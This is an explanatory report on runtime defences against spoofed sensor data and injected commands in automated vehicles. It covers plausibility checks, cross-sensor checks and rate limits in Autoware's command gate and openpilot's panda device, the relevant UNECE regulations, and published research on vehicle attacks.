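# Plausibility checks, sensor cross-checks and rate limits as defences against false data in automated vehicles

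## How false data reaches an automated vehicle, and what a runtime check does

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which software controls steering, acceleration and braking. The software acts on sensor readings and on messages between the vehicle's computers. An attacker who can falsify either may cause the vehicle to brake for an obstacle that does not exist, drift out of its lane or miss something in its path. Several defences operate while the vehicle is driving. A plausibility check tests whether a value could be true, a cross-sensor check compares sensors that should describe the same fact, and a rate limit caps how fast a value, usually a command, may change. All of them can work without knowing how the false data got in.

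In June 2026, a forum of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, with common safety requirements and a shared validation method (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). A separate, older regulation, UN Regulation 155, covers vehicle cyber security.

### From a reading to a movement

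Suppose a lorry has stopped 80 metres ahead. A camera records it as pixels, which capture colour and shape but don't directly measure distance. Lidar times the echoes of laser pulses to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar does something similar with radio waves, at coarser resolution, and also measures how fast the object is approaching. Perception software turns these data into a description such as "lorry, 80 metres, stationary", follows the object from one frame (a single image or scan) to the next, and predicts where it will go.

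Localization software works out where the vehicle is. It uses satellite positioning (GPS and similar systems), inertial sensors that measure acceleration and rotation, and odometry, which estimates the vehicle's own motion from wheels, inertial sensors, cameras or lidar. Self-driving cars need a position accurate to the lane, so they rely heavily on sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one estimate (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025). A planner then chooses a path and a speed, a controller converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands many times a second, and actuators carry out the commands.

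In *SoK*, another survey of that type, Bulusu (2025) describes this loop with a few equations for machines in general. At step $k$ the vehicle has a true state $x_k$, such as its position and speed. The sensors deliver a measurement $y_k = h(x_k, v_k)$, where $v_k$ is noise. From the measurements the software forms an estimate $\hat{x}_k$ and computes a command $u_k = \pi(\hat{x}_k, r_k)$, where $r_k$ is the goal. The command then moves the vehicle to its next state, $x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k)$, where $w_k$ stands for disturbances such as wind. A false $y_k$ therefore makes the estimate wrong, which makes the command wrong, and the vehicle moves wrongly. Bulusu calls the false signal a fault, the wrong estimate an error, and the breach of a safety condition a failure. A runtime check has to interrupt this sequence before the failure.

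### Spoofing and injection

Injected data are false sensor readings or commands that an attacker causes the software to receive. They can arrive by two routes, which require different access. One is sensor spoofing, which acts on the sensor from outside, for example with light or radio signals. The attacker needs suitable equipment and a position from which the signal reaches the sensor, but no access to the vehicle's computers. Bulusu notes that such attacks bypass conventional cyber defences because they work entirely at the physical layer.

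In message injection, an attacker places a false message on the vehicle's internal network or in its middleware, the software layer through which programs exchange data. This requires access to the vehicle's internal systems, such as through a compromised control unit or a device on the network. Many vehicles use a Controller Area Network (CAN) bus, a shared line on which every unit receives every message. The original version of CAN has no way to verify the sender.

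Valasek and Miller (2015), in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, controlled some physical functions of an unmodified 2014 Jeep Cherokee from a distance. This answered critics of early injection research, who had objected that an attacker would need close physical access to the car. The manufacturer recalled the affected models and issued an update (CERT Coordination Center, *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled*, 2015). In this work and its sequel, *Advanced CAN Injection Techniques for Vehicle Networks* (Miller and Valasek, 2016), the researchers found that plausibility checks in production controllers often resisted injected messages that did not fit the vehicle's state, such as its speed.

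The Jeep did not react to the attack as a whole. In *Lessons Learned from Hacking a Car*, Miller (2019) wrote that the pair had attacked it successfully hundreds of times and that it never took any significant defensive action. He argued that no vehicle can be perfectly secure, so designers should add systems that detect an attack and respond, for instance by warning the driver and switching off the features most open to manipulation.

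### What authentication proves

The usual remedy for injection is authentication. The sender attaches a code computed with a secret key, and the receiver verifies the code before acting on the message. *Risk Assessment and Threat Modeling for safe autonomous driving technology* (Wong Paz, Balan and colleagues, 2025) recommends authentication against forged sensor identities and forged commands on the internal network. Against tampering with the vehicle's surroundings, it recommends using several sensors, so that if one is attacked, the others can expose it.

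A valid authentication code proves only that the holder of a key sent the message and that nobody altered it on the way. A lidar under a spoofing attack is still a genuine lidar with a genuine key, so it will authenticate a false scan just as correctly as a true one.

North American vehicles use short-lived certificates to sign the radio messages they send each other. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) credits this system with shutting out unenrolled senders and catching replayed messages. But a compromised vehicle with valid credentials, or one with tampered sensors, can still broadcast a false position or speed that passes every cryptographic check. *A Survey of Security Threats and Trust Management* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about authorised senders who report false data.

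According to *Robust Multicast Origin Authentication in MACsec and CANsec for Automotive Scenarios* (2025), existing protections such as MACsec and CANsec do not guarantee which member of a group sent a message when it goes to several receivers at once, as is normal in a car. The paper sets out requirements for an added layer to authenticate the sender, and warns that a poorly designed scheme will discard legitimate messages. Plausibility checks can also do this.

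UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), in the version in force since January 2025, requires a manufacturer seeking approval for a vehicle type to carry out an exhaustive risk assessment, put proportionate mitigations in place and test them. The vehicle type must also have measures to detect and prevent cyber attacks and to supply data for later analysis. An approval authority examines the documents and tests a vehicle. It must refuse approval if the manufacturer has skipped the assessment or failed to protect the vehicle type against the risks it found.

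An annex to the UNECE regulation lists threats that the assessment must consider, including spoofed messages (such as satellite positioning messages), malicious messages on the internal network and manipulation of sensor data. The matching mitigations are worded with different strength. Vehicles "shall" verify the authenticity and integrity of messages they receive, while measures to detect malicious internal messages "should be considered". Comparing data from different sources is listed only as a measure that "could" mitigate manipulated sensor data, in an entry on falsified driving data such as speed and mileage. The regulation therefore requires detection but lets the manufacturer choose the check, and it sets no maximum detection delay or false-alarm rate.

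The regulation is still changing. WP.29's *UN R155* (2023), a supplement adopted that year, improved the explanations and examples of spoofing threats. GRVA, the UN working party on automated and connected vehicles, has sent a further draft supplement clarifying the regulation's scope to a vote in March 2027.

### Three ways to doubt a value

A plausibility check tests whether a value in a vehicle's data could be real, without needing a second sensor that measures the same quantity. The simplest form, the range check, compares one value with fixed lower and upper bounds. A steering angle beyond the mechanical stop, for example, cannot be genuine. More complex checks use physics or context. They can detect that a speed is impossible for a car that was stationary half a second earlier, even if the car could reach that speed given more time.

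A cross-sensor check computes a residual, the difference between a measured value and the value that another sensor or a model predicts, and raises an alarm when the residual exceeds a threshold. An alarm means that at least one of the two values is wrong, but the residual alone is not enough to determine which.

A cross-sensor check differs from sensor fusion, even when both use the same inputs. Suppose satellite positioning places the car ten metres to the left of where odometry places it. Fusion that weights the two equally reports a position five metres from each, without flagging the disagreement. A cross-sensor check compares the two positions and raises an alarm because they differ by ten metres. It would not detect a coordinated attack that falsifies several inputs so that they agree with each other.

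A rate limit works like the daily withdrawal limit on a bank card, which caps what anyone can take before somebody notices, without distinguishing a thief from the owner. In a vehicle, the limit usually applies to a command, such as the change in steering angle per second. Autoware, an open-source driving system, applies limits of this kind in a command filter between the controller and the actuators. A rate limit can slow the effect of a false command even when no alarm sounds and nobody has found the command's source.

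All of these checks have to allow for noise. *From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (2026), a study of warnings that vehicles exchange by radio, describes a simple case, an optional check on the position that a sender declares. The receiver first applies a range check, dropping the report if the declared position lies beyond radio range plus a margin. It also drops the report if $|d_{\text{decl}} - \hat{d}| > \tau_p \hat{d}$, where $d_{\text{decl}}$ is the distance to the declared position, $\hat{d}$ is the receiver's own estimate based on signal strength or other signal features, and $\tau_p$ is the tolerance.

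The estimate carries a random relative error with standard deviation $\sigma_p$, and this error alone will sometimes make an honest report fail. If the tolerance is three times $\sigma_p$, and both are small, about 0.27 per cent of honest reports fail. At ten checks a second with independent errors, this would raise a false alarm every 37 seconds on average. A wider tolerance reduces false alarms but lets larger falsehoods through. During tuning, the check's designers tried penalising senders whose reports failed, but stopped because noise was lowering the trust scores of honest vehicles. The check also cannot test a forwarded report, since the receiver has no signal from the original sender to measure.

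### Misses, alarms and the time available

A miss occurs when a check lets false data pass without an alarm. A false alarm is an alarm on genuine data, and the false-alarm rate is the share of checks on genuine data that raise one. Because attacks are rare, nearly all alarms in ordinary service will be false. The fallback is what the vehicle does after an alarm, such as ignoring a sensor, slowing down or stopping in its lane. It has to be acceptable when nothing is wrong, because stopping abruptly in fast traffic over a noisy reading creates a hazard.

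Accuracy is only half of the matter, because an alarm can be correct and too late. Detection delay is the time from the first false input to the alarm. Time to hazard is the time from the start of an attack to a dangerous state. The defence works only if

detection delay + time for the fallback to take effect < time to hazard.

Suppose a false steering command would carry a car out of its lane in two seconds, and the fallback needs 1.2 seconds to bring it back under control. The check then has 0.8 seconds to detect the false command, during which a car at 108 km/h travels 24 metres. A designer can gain time by making detection faster, which usually causes more false alarms, or by setting a rate limit that makes the false command take effect more slowly. The rate limit therefore affects how quickly the checks must work, which is the main reason to study the three defences together.

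### Why false data tends to show

The 2025 survey by Zhang and colleagues gives the broadest view of how attacks and defences meet in practice. It covers 121 papers, drawn mainly from work published between 2015 and 2025, on cars, ground robots and drones. Attacks on the networks of connected vehicles fall outside it, as do systems in which a single learned model does all the driving. The survey sorts defences by where they interrupt an error:

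| Class of defence | Where it acts |
|---|---|
| Hardened hardware and vetting of raw signals | At the sensor |
| Fusion of perception sensors | Where detections merge |
| Fusion of localization sensors | Where position estimates merge |
| More robust AI models | In the models' outputs |
| Spatial, temporal and contextual consistency checks | On detected and tracked objects |
| Control software defences | On plans and commands |
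| Collaboration between vehicles | On data that several vehicles can confirm |

Plausibility and cross-sensor checks belong mostly with the consistency checks, and limits on commands with the control software defences.

Only 4 of the survey's 59 attacks on object detection or localization (about 7 per cent) had been tested against sensor fusion. An attack that removes an object from the lidar data may fail if the camera still detects it, so a success rate measured on one sensor can overstate the danger to a complete vehicle. But Zhang and colleagues point out that fusion does not guarantee safety and that some adaptive attacks have corrupted fused results. Researchers have not reported how a vehicle with several sensors would respond to most of the 59 attacks.

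Whether a false reading affects the brakes or steering depends on its precision and continuity. Precision is how exactly the attacker controls the error. Weather, lighting and sensor noise reduce it, and an attacker rarely knows the victim's exact sensors, software or state. A ghost object that appears at the wrong distance, or beside the road, may not affect how the vehicle drives. Continuity is how reliably the error persists from frame to frame, which matters because tracking software and filters smooth out brief faults. A phantom obstacle has to last for several frames before the planner treats it as real, and an object that vanishes for one frame usually stays on the tracker's list. Baidu's Apollo, another open-source driving system, smooths the paths of detected objects before predicting their motion, and sometimes makes no prediction for an object that is barely moving.

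False data is hard to sustain over many frames. A falsification that succeeded in 90 per cent of frames, independently each time, would succeed in ten consecutive frames only about 35 per cent of the time. A consistency check can find the resulting gaps and inaccuracies, such as an object that flickers, jumps, casts no lidar shadow or moves in a way no car could. Each additional frame the attacker needs also gives the check another chance to raise an alarm before the vehicle reacts.

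This advantage holds only if the irregularities of an attack can be distinguished from those of ordinary driving, where rain or other traffic can also make detections of real objects flicker. Zhang and colleagues call for rigorous models of that difference. They also judge that defences in control software work best against large or persistent deviations and less well against subtle ones. Some attacks on localization begin with very small position errors that grow over time, so each new reading looks much like the last. A check has to combine evidence from many readings to detect these attacks, which delays detection.

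## Value checks and the command filter in Autoware

The simplest runtime checks test one value at a time. Autoware is convenient for studying them because its code is open and covers every stage of driving from sensing to control. It consists of many programs, called nodes, which exchange messages through ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2), a middleware for robots. A node publishes messages on a named topic, such as the vehicle's position, and every node that subscribes to the topic receives them.

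According to Autoware's *Control component design*, a controller called the trajectory follower produces the steering and speed commands. Each command contains a target steering angle, steering rate, speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). The command passes through a gate, which limits abnormal values, and then to the software that operates the particular car's steering, throttle and brakes.

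Haque, Dasgupta and Rahman (2026) note in *LLMSec-AV*, a study of weaknesses in Autoware's code, that any program with access to the ROS 2 message transport can publish on a topic or change a node's settings unless the builder has turned on optional security plugins. Without those plugins, the receiving node can check a message only by its content.

### What a message type leaves unchecked

Every ROS 2 message has a type, which fixes its fields. Autoware's *ackermann kinematic model* lists the control command's steering angle, speed, acceleration and jerk as 32-bit floating-point numbers. The type rules out text in these fields but allows any number, so a steering angle of 400 radians, more than sixty full turns, is correctly typed. Before a node uses a value, it must check four things about it.

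The value must be finite. IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic, reserves codes for plus and minus infinity and for "not a number" (NaN), the result of an undefined operation such as zero divided by zero. A ROS 2 floating-point field can hold all three.

It must also pass a range check.

The sender and receiver must use the same unit and coordinate frame. If a sender means 20 degrees and the receiver reads 20 radians, a range check will catch it. But if the sender means 0.3 degrees and the receiver reads 0.3 radians, the wheels turn 17 degrees, a plausible angle that the check would accept. A steering angle with left and right swapped also passes any range check with symmetrical bounds. In April 2026 Autoware added comments to its message definitions stating, for example, that the reported steering angle is in radians and that a probability lies between 0 and 1. These comments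 help programmers, but neither the compiler nor the middleware enforces them.

Finally, the value must be recent. An unchanged position may mean that the car is parked or that the localization program has failed. Haque and colleagues note that a subscriber cannot tell unchanged data from a failed publisher unless it checks timestamps or uses the middleware's own liveness signals. A staleness check compares the message's timestamp with the current time and rejects anything too old. At 108 km/h, a position half a second old is 15 metres behind the car.

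Arrival order cannot substitute for this check. Under Autoware's specification of the command topic, */control/command/control_cmd*, the last command to arrive is the valid one, even if an earlier arrival has a later timestamp, so a delayed message could replace a fresher one. Timestamps help against delays and failures, but an attacker who can forge a message can usually forge its timestamp too, unless authentication covers both.

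A value can pass all four tests and still be wrong. Haque and colleagues describe a fault in which one part of a program updates the vehicle's position while a second part is reading it. The second part may get a mixture of the old and new coordinates and compute a command that looks like any other but is based on a position the car has never been in.

### How "not a number" passes a steering clamp

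Even a range check can fail if the programmer writes it in the usual way. Haque and colleagues illustrate this with a simple steering controller. It subtracts the car's reported position $x$ from the target position $x_t$ and multiplies the difference by a constant $k$, so that the steering command is $s = k(x_t - x)$. Two lines of code then clamp the command, which means replacing a value beyond a limit with the limit itself:

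1. If $s > s_{\max}$, set $s$ to $s_{\max}$.
2. If $s < -s_{\max}$, set $s$ to $-s_{\max}$.

For any ordinary number, the result lies between the two limits. If the reported position is NaN, however, $s$ is also NaN, because subtracting NaN from a number gives NaN, and so does multiplying it by a constant. Under IEEE 754, every greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false, so the test $s > s_{\max}$ in line 1 is false, and so is the test in line 2. Neither line changes the value, and the controller sends NaN to the steering actuator.

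The code looks correct because a real number that is neither too large nor too small must be in range. NaN is neither too large nor too small, so the code lets it through even though it isn't in range. The remedy is to accept $s$ only if $-s_{\max} \le s$ and $s \le s_{\max}$ are both true. NaN fails both comparisons, so the program rejects it. The two versions differ only in how they treat NaN.

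Positive infinity causes a different problem because it exceeds $s_{\max}$, so the ordinary clamp turns it into the largest permitted steering angle. The output is finite and in range, but the car steers to its limit because of a meaningless input. It is therefore safer to check that the incoming position is finite before calculating anything from it.

A rate limiter also has to reject NaN before storing it. The limiter keeps the previous command in memory and adds a small permitted change to it to produce the next one. If the stored command is ever NaN, every later command is NaN too, even after the input has recovered.

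### Searching the code for missing checks

To find such gaps before the car drives, developers usually use static analysers, which check source code against fixed rules without running it. Haque and colleagues compared four of these tools with large language models on Autoware. They first compiled a list of 18 classes of weakness from vulnerability records, security advisories and research papers. Seven are specific to automated driving, and the other eleven are general programming weaknesses that become more serious in a vehicle.

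Twelve of the 18 classes can be written directly as static-analysis rules, including a missing test for NaN or infinity. The other six cannot:

- checking a fact about the vehicle and acting on it after it has changed
- confusing coordinate frames or units
- failing to check whether a safety-critical input is stale
- leaving a safety-critical interface without authentication
- accepting unverified input from other vehicles or remote operators
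- responding unsafely when a sensor or component fails

In these six, safe and unsafe code can look the same. Whether a missing age check matters depends on how the value affects the car, and the variable name "angle" isn't enough to tell whether the programmer meant degrees. Fixed rules therefore cannot directly search for these six, which include two of the four things a node should establish about a value (that it has the right unit and frame, and that it is fresh).

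To measure detection, the researchers inferred 46 weak places in the code from fixes that Autoware's developers made after the version under study. They ran two language models on 161 functions. The best configuration, Codestral with the list of classes in its instructions, marked 35 of the 46 places (76 per cent). Of the four static analysers, three marked none, and cppcheck marked one while raising 1,301 alerts.

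The 76 per cent needs some care because a finding counted as correct if it fell within ten lines of a known weakness, so a model that marked many lines would score some hits by luck. The researchers estimated that Codestral's findings would have matched about 38 per cent if scattered at random over the same code. The sample also favoured the models, because 41 of the 161 functions were included for containing a known issue. The best arrangement produced about 2.2 findings per function. At that rate, the 1,106 functions that a keyword search tagged as safety-critical would yield some 2,400 findings for people to review.

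The list of classes had a clearer benefit for sorting findings than for detection. With the list, Codestral assigned 82 per cent of its findings to a class, compared with none without it, which helps a reviewer decide what to read first. Codestral still marked 32 of the 46 places without the list. The other model, gpt-oss, marked 10 without it and 20 with it, but the researchers ran each arrangement only once.

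Haque and colleagues also tried to confirm 187 of the models' findings by fuzzing, which runs code on large numbers of generated inputs to provoke a fault. They confirmed none. In 173 cases the test program did not compile, mostly because it lacked the right ROS 2 message types. Thirteen tests ran for their full 15 minutes without a fault, and one compiled too late to run. Nearly all the findings are therefore untested, and nobody knows how many are real. The two models are small enough to run on a desktop computer, so the study is a poor guide to what the strongest models of late 2026 would find.

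### The command gate

Developers cannot count on finding every missing check, so it makes sense to put a filter at the end of the chain. Autoware's filter has a predecessor in Autoware.AI, an earlier generation of the software. Around 2020, a code change called *Lateral limitation filter by twist_filter* added limits on sideways acceleration and jerk to prevent sudden movements when localization failed. Autoware.AI estimated the car's position by matching lidar scans to a map. If the match suddenly jumps a metre to one side, the controller steers sharply to correct a one-metre deviation from the path that doesn't exist.

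The filter worked out its steering limits from a simple model of a car that travels at constant speed without its tyres slipping. In the standard version of such a model, a car with speed $v$, wheelbase $L$ and front-wheel angle $\delta$ has a sideways acceleration of

$$a = \frac{v^2 \tan\delta}{L}.$$

A limit on $a$ therefore becomes a limit on $\delta$ that tightens as the car goes faster. An older filter limited sideways acceleration only by adjusting speed, and it had bugs. The developers moved the limit to steering because steering generally affects sideways motion more. They had accidental failures in mind, but a limit on the command works the same way if spoofing makes the position wrong.

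The current filter is part of the command gate, described in Autoware's *vehicle_cmd_gate*. The gate first chooses whether to forward commands from the automated driving software, an external operator or the emergency handler. TIER IV's *Vehicle Cmd Gate*, which documents an early ROS 2 version, adds that no command passes until the system receives an "engage" signal.

The gate then compares the chosen command with several limits:

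| Quantity | What the limit caps |
|---|---|
| Speed | The speed that software may request |
| Forward acceleration | How quickly speed may change |
| Forward jerk | How quickly acceleration may change |
| Steering angle | How far the wheels may turn |
| Steering rate | How quickly that angle may change |
| Sideways acceleration | How hard the car may corner at its current speed |
| Sideways jerk | How quickly cornering force may build up |
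| Steering difference | How far the commanded angle may be from the measured one |

Most of these limits vary with speed. The integrator, who fits the software to a particular car, supplies a list of reference speeds and a list of limits of the same length, and the gate interpolates between them. If the limit is $l_1$ at speed $v_1$ and $l_2$ at speed $v_2$, then at a speed $v$ between the two it is

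$$l(v) = l_1 + \frac{v - v_1}{v_2 - v_1}(l_2 - l_1).$$

For example, if the sideways jerk limit is 4 m/s³ at 10 m/s and 2 m/s³ at 20 m/s, the limit at 15 m/s is 3 m/s³.

A second set of limits applies while the car switches from manual or remote driving to autonomous mode. The new source may command a very different steering angle from the old one, and the gate prevents an abrupt jump between them. Turn indicators, hazard lights and gear keep their old commands until new ones arrive.

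The gate also monitors heartbeats, regular signals that show a component is still running. One comes from Autoware's own emergency system and another from an external module that can request an emergency stop. The gate checks the external heartbeat by default and will not start without it. If the internal heartbeat times out, or an external emergency stop is active, the gate sends a stop command.

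When the filter changes a command, the gate publishes an activation signal. Autoware's documentation describes the filter as a final guard that removes abnormal values, not as a way to improve comfort, since smoothing belongs in the controller. The planner should also have already respected the car's limits. Autoware's *Velocity Smoother* finds the highest speed at which each point of a curve satisfies a limit on steering rate, and slows the car to match. If the filter activates during autonomous driving, then, something upstream has gone wrong. The cause could be an injected command, but when the filter is often active, the documentation's first suggestion is that the controller needs tuning. The signal is therefore a good reason to investigate but weak evidence of an attack.

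The gate's documentation names all its limits but gives no default values. Two neighbouring stages do have published defaults. The velocity smoother, which acts before the gate, plans for at most 20 m/s, with acceleration up to 1.0 m/s² and braking down to −0.5 m/s² in normal driving. After the gate, a converter turns accelerations into pedal positions and caps the throttle at 0.4 and the brake at 0.8. Such limits are also data, and one of Haque and colleagues' 18 classes is a failure to validate a setting that affects safety limits. A defender has to control who can change these settings while the car is running. The topic behind the gate needs the same protection, because the gate can only limit commands that pass through it.

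Not every car running Autoware has this filter. Autoware Core, the minimal version, has a gate that sets only the driving mode and gear, according to Autoware.

### What a rate limit does in one second

Suppose the gate receives a new command every 0.03 seconds, which is Autoware's default control period, and an integrator has set the steering-rate limit at 0.3 radians per second. The second figure is only an illustration. If $c_k$ is the angle that the controller requests in cycle $k$, $u_k$ the angle that the gate passes on, $R$ the rate limit and $\Delta t$ the length of a cycle, then

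$$u_k = u_{k-1} + \max\bigl(-R\,\Delta t,\ \min(R\,\Delta t,\ c_k - u_{k-1})\bigr).$$

The angle can change by at most $0.3 \times 0.03 = 0.009$ radians per cycle, or about half a degree. If a false position makes the requested angle jump from 0 to 0.3 radians (17 degrees), the gate spreads the jump over 34 cycles, or about 1.02 seconds.

If only one command is false, the wheels are off by at most half a degree for one cycle, and the gate can correct the error in the next. The limit is therefore a nearly complete defence against an isolated false command. If the false commands continue, the full angle gets through after a second, so the limit only gives the other checks and the fallback more time to respond.

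The rate limit delays a genuine swerve as much as a false one. If a car with a wheelbase of 2.7 metres, travelling at 18 km/h, could turn its wheels to 0.3 radians at once, it would move about 1.4 metres sideways in the first second. With the rate limit, it moves about 0.46 metres, ignoring the delay in the steering mechanism in both cases. The reduction helps if the command is false, but if the car is swerving to avoid a child, it moves only a third as far sideways in that second. The gate can't distinguish the two cases from the commanded angle, because it is 0.3 radians in both.

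The same calculation shows why one fixed steering-rate limit does not suit every speed. To corner at 3 m/s², this car needs a wheel angle of about 0.31 radians at 18 km/h but only 0.013 radians at 90 km/h. At 0.3 radians per second, reaching that angle takes about a second at the lower speed and two cycles, or 0.06 seconds, at the higher speed. A limit that is strict in a car park therefore barely restricts steering on a motorway. A limit on sideways jerk corrects this by directly capping how fast the cornering force grows. At 3 m/s³, the car would need a full second to reach 3 m/s² at either speed. A command within every limit may still be dangerous in a particular place, and experiments on the driver-assistance system openpilot have tested this.

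Strict limits have caused practical problems for Autoware's developers. In Autoware.AI, a change recorded in Autoware's *runtime_manager* raised the default limit on sideways acceleration to the maximum because the car could not take some sharp curves. Autoware's *Reducing start delays on real vehicles* reports that the current gate's jerk filter used to delay the change from braking to accelerating by several hundred milliseconds when a car moved off. It also gives passenger comfort as the reason for such filters, which contradicts the gate's documentation. For cars controlled through pedals, that documentation recommends a much looser jerk limit at low speed, since a strict one causes slow starts and lets the car roll on hills.

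In all these cases the commands were genuine and the limit was too tight for them. Loosening the limit restores normal driving but also lets a false command take effect sooner.

### Clamping, rejecting and stopping

A program that finds a bad command can clamp it, reject it or stop the car. Autoware's command specification uses clamping: if a command exceeds a physical limit, the vehicle carries out the nearest permitted value. The car therefore always has a command to follow. Autoware.Auto, an earlier ROS 2 version of the system, made this a design principle. Its *vehicle interface design* describes a safety component that should always be able to make a command safe, and that reports warnings separately so that an error never interrupts the flow of commands.

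Clamping works well for a genuine command that is slightly too large. If a controller requests a steering angle of 0.52 radians and the limit is 0.5, then 0.5 is probably close to what the situation needs. Clamping works much less well for a false command, because the car still follows the command up to the limit. It turns a clearly wrong request for 400 radians into full steering lock, unless a rate limit slows the change. Clamping also can't correct NaN, which has no nearest permitted value.

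For values like these, rejection is better. The receiver ignores the command and either keeps using the last good one or computes a substitute. This works well for one or two cycles, since the right steering angle rarely changes much in 0.06 seconds. After a second, rejection may be worse than clamping, because a car that holds its old angle at the start of a bend will leave the road. Rejection therefore needs a time limit, after which the car responds differently.

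The third response is to stop the vehicle. Autoware's specification requires an emergency stop if commands do not arrive often enough for the vehicle's current speed. An integrator can also replace the default gate with one that checks each source of commands for timeouts. According to Autoware, this gate switches to a built-in stop command if the selected source is unavailable.

Autoware has a separate monitor for the command topic, which normally carries about 33 messages a second. By default, it issues a warning when the rate falls below 5 a second, and an error when the rate falls below 1 or no message arrives for a full second. The wide margin avoids alarms over brief delays in a busy computer, but a car at 108 km/h covers 30 metres in that second. The monitor is meant to detect a controller that has stopped or become very slow, and it does not detect the high rate that extra messages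 on the topic would produce. Under the specification, the vehicle's own interface should report rates that are too high as well as too low, so an integrator concerned about message injection needs to make sure that it does.

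## Fixed limits on steering and acceleration in openpilot

openpilot, a driver-assistance system from comma.ai, enforces its limits in a separate device, whereas Autoware's command gate is a program that runs alongside the programs it limits. openpilot keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, using a neural network that predicts a path directly from camera images. Owners fit it to ordinary cars. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that its use spans over 300 car models, 10,000 users and 100 million miles.

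Openpilot is a Level 2 system on the industry's 0-to-5 scale of driving automation. The software steers and controls the speed, but the driver has to watch the road all the time and step in when something goes wrong, and the limits depend on the driver doing so.

### The design argument

comma.ai's documentation, *Safety*, states two main requirements:

- Pressing the brake pedal or the cancel button must always hand control back to the driver at once.
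- The car's movement must never change so fast that a driver has no time for a safe response.

A small device called the panda connects the driving computer to the car's CAN bus and enforces openpilot's limits on steering and acceleration. According to a comma.ai blog post, *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, the panda's firmware (the software built into the device) keeps a variable that records whether openpilot may control the car. Switching on cruise control sets the variable, and cancelling cruise control or touching the brake clears it. While it is clear, the panda blocks control messages. According to opendbc, the code library that contains this firmware, the panda also sends nothing after starting up until the software selects a safety mode.

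When openpilot is in control, it uses only the messages that the carmaker designed for driver assistance, so the car's own protections still work. The panda adds a second layer of limits by restricting how openpilot can use those messages, with rules that comma.ai wrote after testing injected commands on cars.

These limits don't rely on the neural network or any other software in the driving computer. A command has to pass the same limits whether it results from a spoofed camera image, a programming error or a false message inside the computer. The panda can block a command because the driver is there to steer and, according to the blog post, "in a level 2 system, doing nothing is always a safe option". The driver is both the detector and the fallback in the timing condition for any runtime defence, and the limits are meant to make the time to hazard long enough for a person to notice a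 problem and take over.

### How much movement the limits allow

openpilot's software may accelerate the car by at most 2 m/s² and brake by at most 3.5 m/s². These are range checks on the command. For steering, comma.ai expresses the limit as a result: it takes 0.9 seconds of maximum actuation to move the car 1 metre sideways.

If the sideways acceleration $a$ is constant over that time, the distance is $d = \tfrac{1}{2}at^2$, which gives

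$$a = \frac{2 \times 1}{0.9^2} \approx 2.5 \text{ m/s}^2.$$

A car 1.8 metres wide, centred in a lane 3.5 metres wide, has 0.85 metres of space on each side, so a deviation of 1 metre puts its wheels over the line.

Researchers often assume that a driver needs 2.5 seconds to notice a problem and start to act. openpilot's acceleration limits fit that reaction time much better than its steering limit does. In 2.5 seconds, a false command at the acceleration limit adds 18 km/h and carries the car about 6 metres too far forward. With a two-second gap at 108 km/h, the vehicle ahead is 60 metres away, so the driver still has room. A false command at the steering limit would carry the car 7.7 metres sideways in the same time, across more than two lanes.

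A driver with both hands on the wheel may not need that long, because they can feel the wheel start to turn and hold it still, and openpilot's design keeps the force needed for this low. But the steering requirement then depends on the driver having their hands on the wheel as well as their eyes on the road.

comma.ai takes its actuator limits from two international standards. ISO 15622 covers adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to the traffic ahead. Its 2018 edition is also the stated basis for the jerk limit in batpilot's *hyundai longitudinal tuning*, the notes of a hobby project derived from openpilot. ISO 11270 covers lane keeping assistance. According to the scope in ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2014), such systems support a driver on highways and similar roads, do not drive automatically, and leave responsibility with the driver at all times. Limits from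 these standards thus already presuppose somebody at the wheel.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets comparable limits for new vehicle types with driver assistance. The openpilot figures below for speed control and steering effort come from *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System* (Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues, 2022).

| Quantity | openpilot | UN Regulation 171, original text |
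|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | 2 m/s² | No figure; must remain "manageable" |
| Braking | 3.5 m/s² | No figure; may be harder if safety requires it |
| Sideways motion | 1 m in 0.9 s at maximum actuation | 3 m/s² for cars and light vans; jerk of 5 m/s³, averaged over half a second |
| Effort to override the steering | Less than 3 newton metres | At most 50 newtons |

The sideways limits are similar. A car whose sideways acceleration rises at 5 m/s³ until it reaches 3 m/s² moves 1 metre sideways in about 1.1 seconds. The override limits differ more. On a steering wheel 38 centimetres across, 50 newtons at the rim produces a torque of 9.5 newton metres, roughly three times openpilot's figure.

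A car may exceed the 3 m/s² limit in a bend if it informs the driver, is not exceeding the speed limit, is not currently warning the driver to pay attention, and remains controllable. For controllability in general, the regulation requires manufacturers to account for the driver's reaction time but doesn't specify it in seconds. It lists a limit on steering output as one possible strategy, among others such as driver monitoring.

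### False commands within the limits

In 2022, Zhou and colleagues tested whether commands within openpilot's limits are safe. They connected openpilot to CARLA, a driving simulator, and falsified its accelerator, brake and steering commands while the car approached a slower vehicle. All the false values stayed within the limits. The researchers assumed the attacker already had access to the car's internal messages and could change the commands.

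Hazards followed in 1,201 of 1,440 runs (83.4 per cent), and 641 runs ended in an accident. A hazard meant the car came too close to the vehicle ahead, stopped for no reason or left its lane. False steering, alone or with false acceleration, led to a hazard after about 1.3 to 1.5 seconds on average, well within the simulated driver's reaction time of 2.5 seconds. With false steering and braking together, the hazard came after about 2.8 seconds.

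The simulation did not include the panda's firmware. Instead, the researchers kept the false values within its limits, assuming the real device would have let those values through. They also left out automatic emergency braking, which brakes hard by itself when a collision is close.

The simulated driver was also unrealistic, because it reacted to warnings, commands beyond the limits and speeding, but not to seeing the car leave its lane. Since the false commands stayed within the limits, it rarely had anything to react to and prevented fewer than 0.1 per cent of the hazards. A real driver would probably have prevented more, at least when only the speed was false and the hazard took longer to develop. The 83.4 per cent is therefore not an estimate of what would happen on a road. The result for false steering without false braking is harder to dismiss, because a driver with a reaction time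 of 2.5 seconds would usually have been too late even after noticing the error at once.

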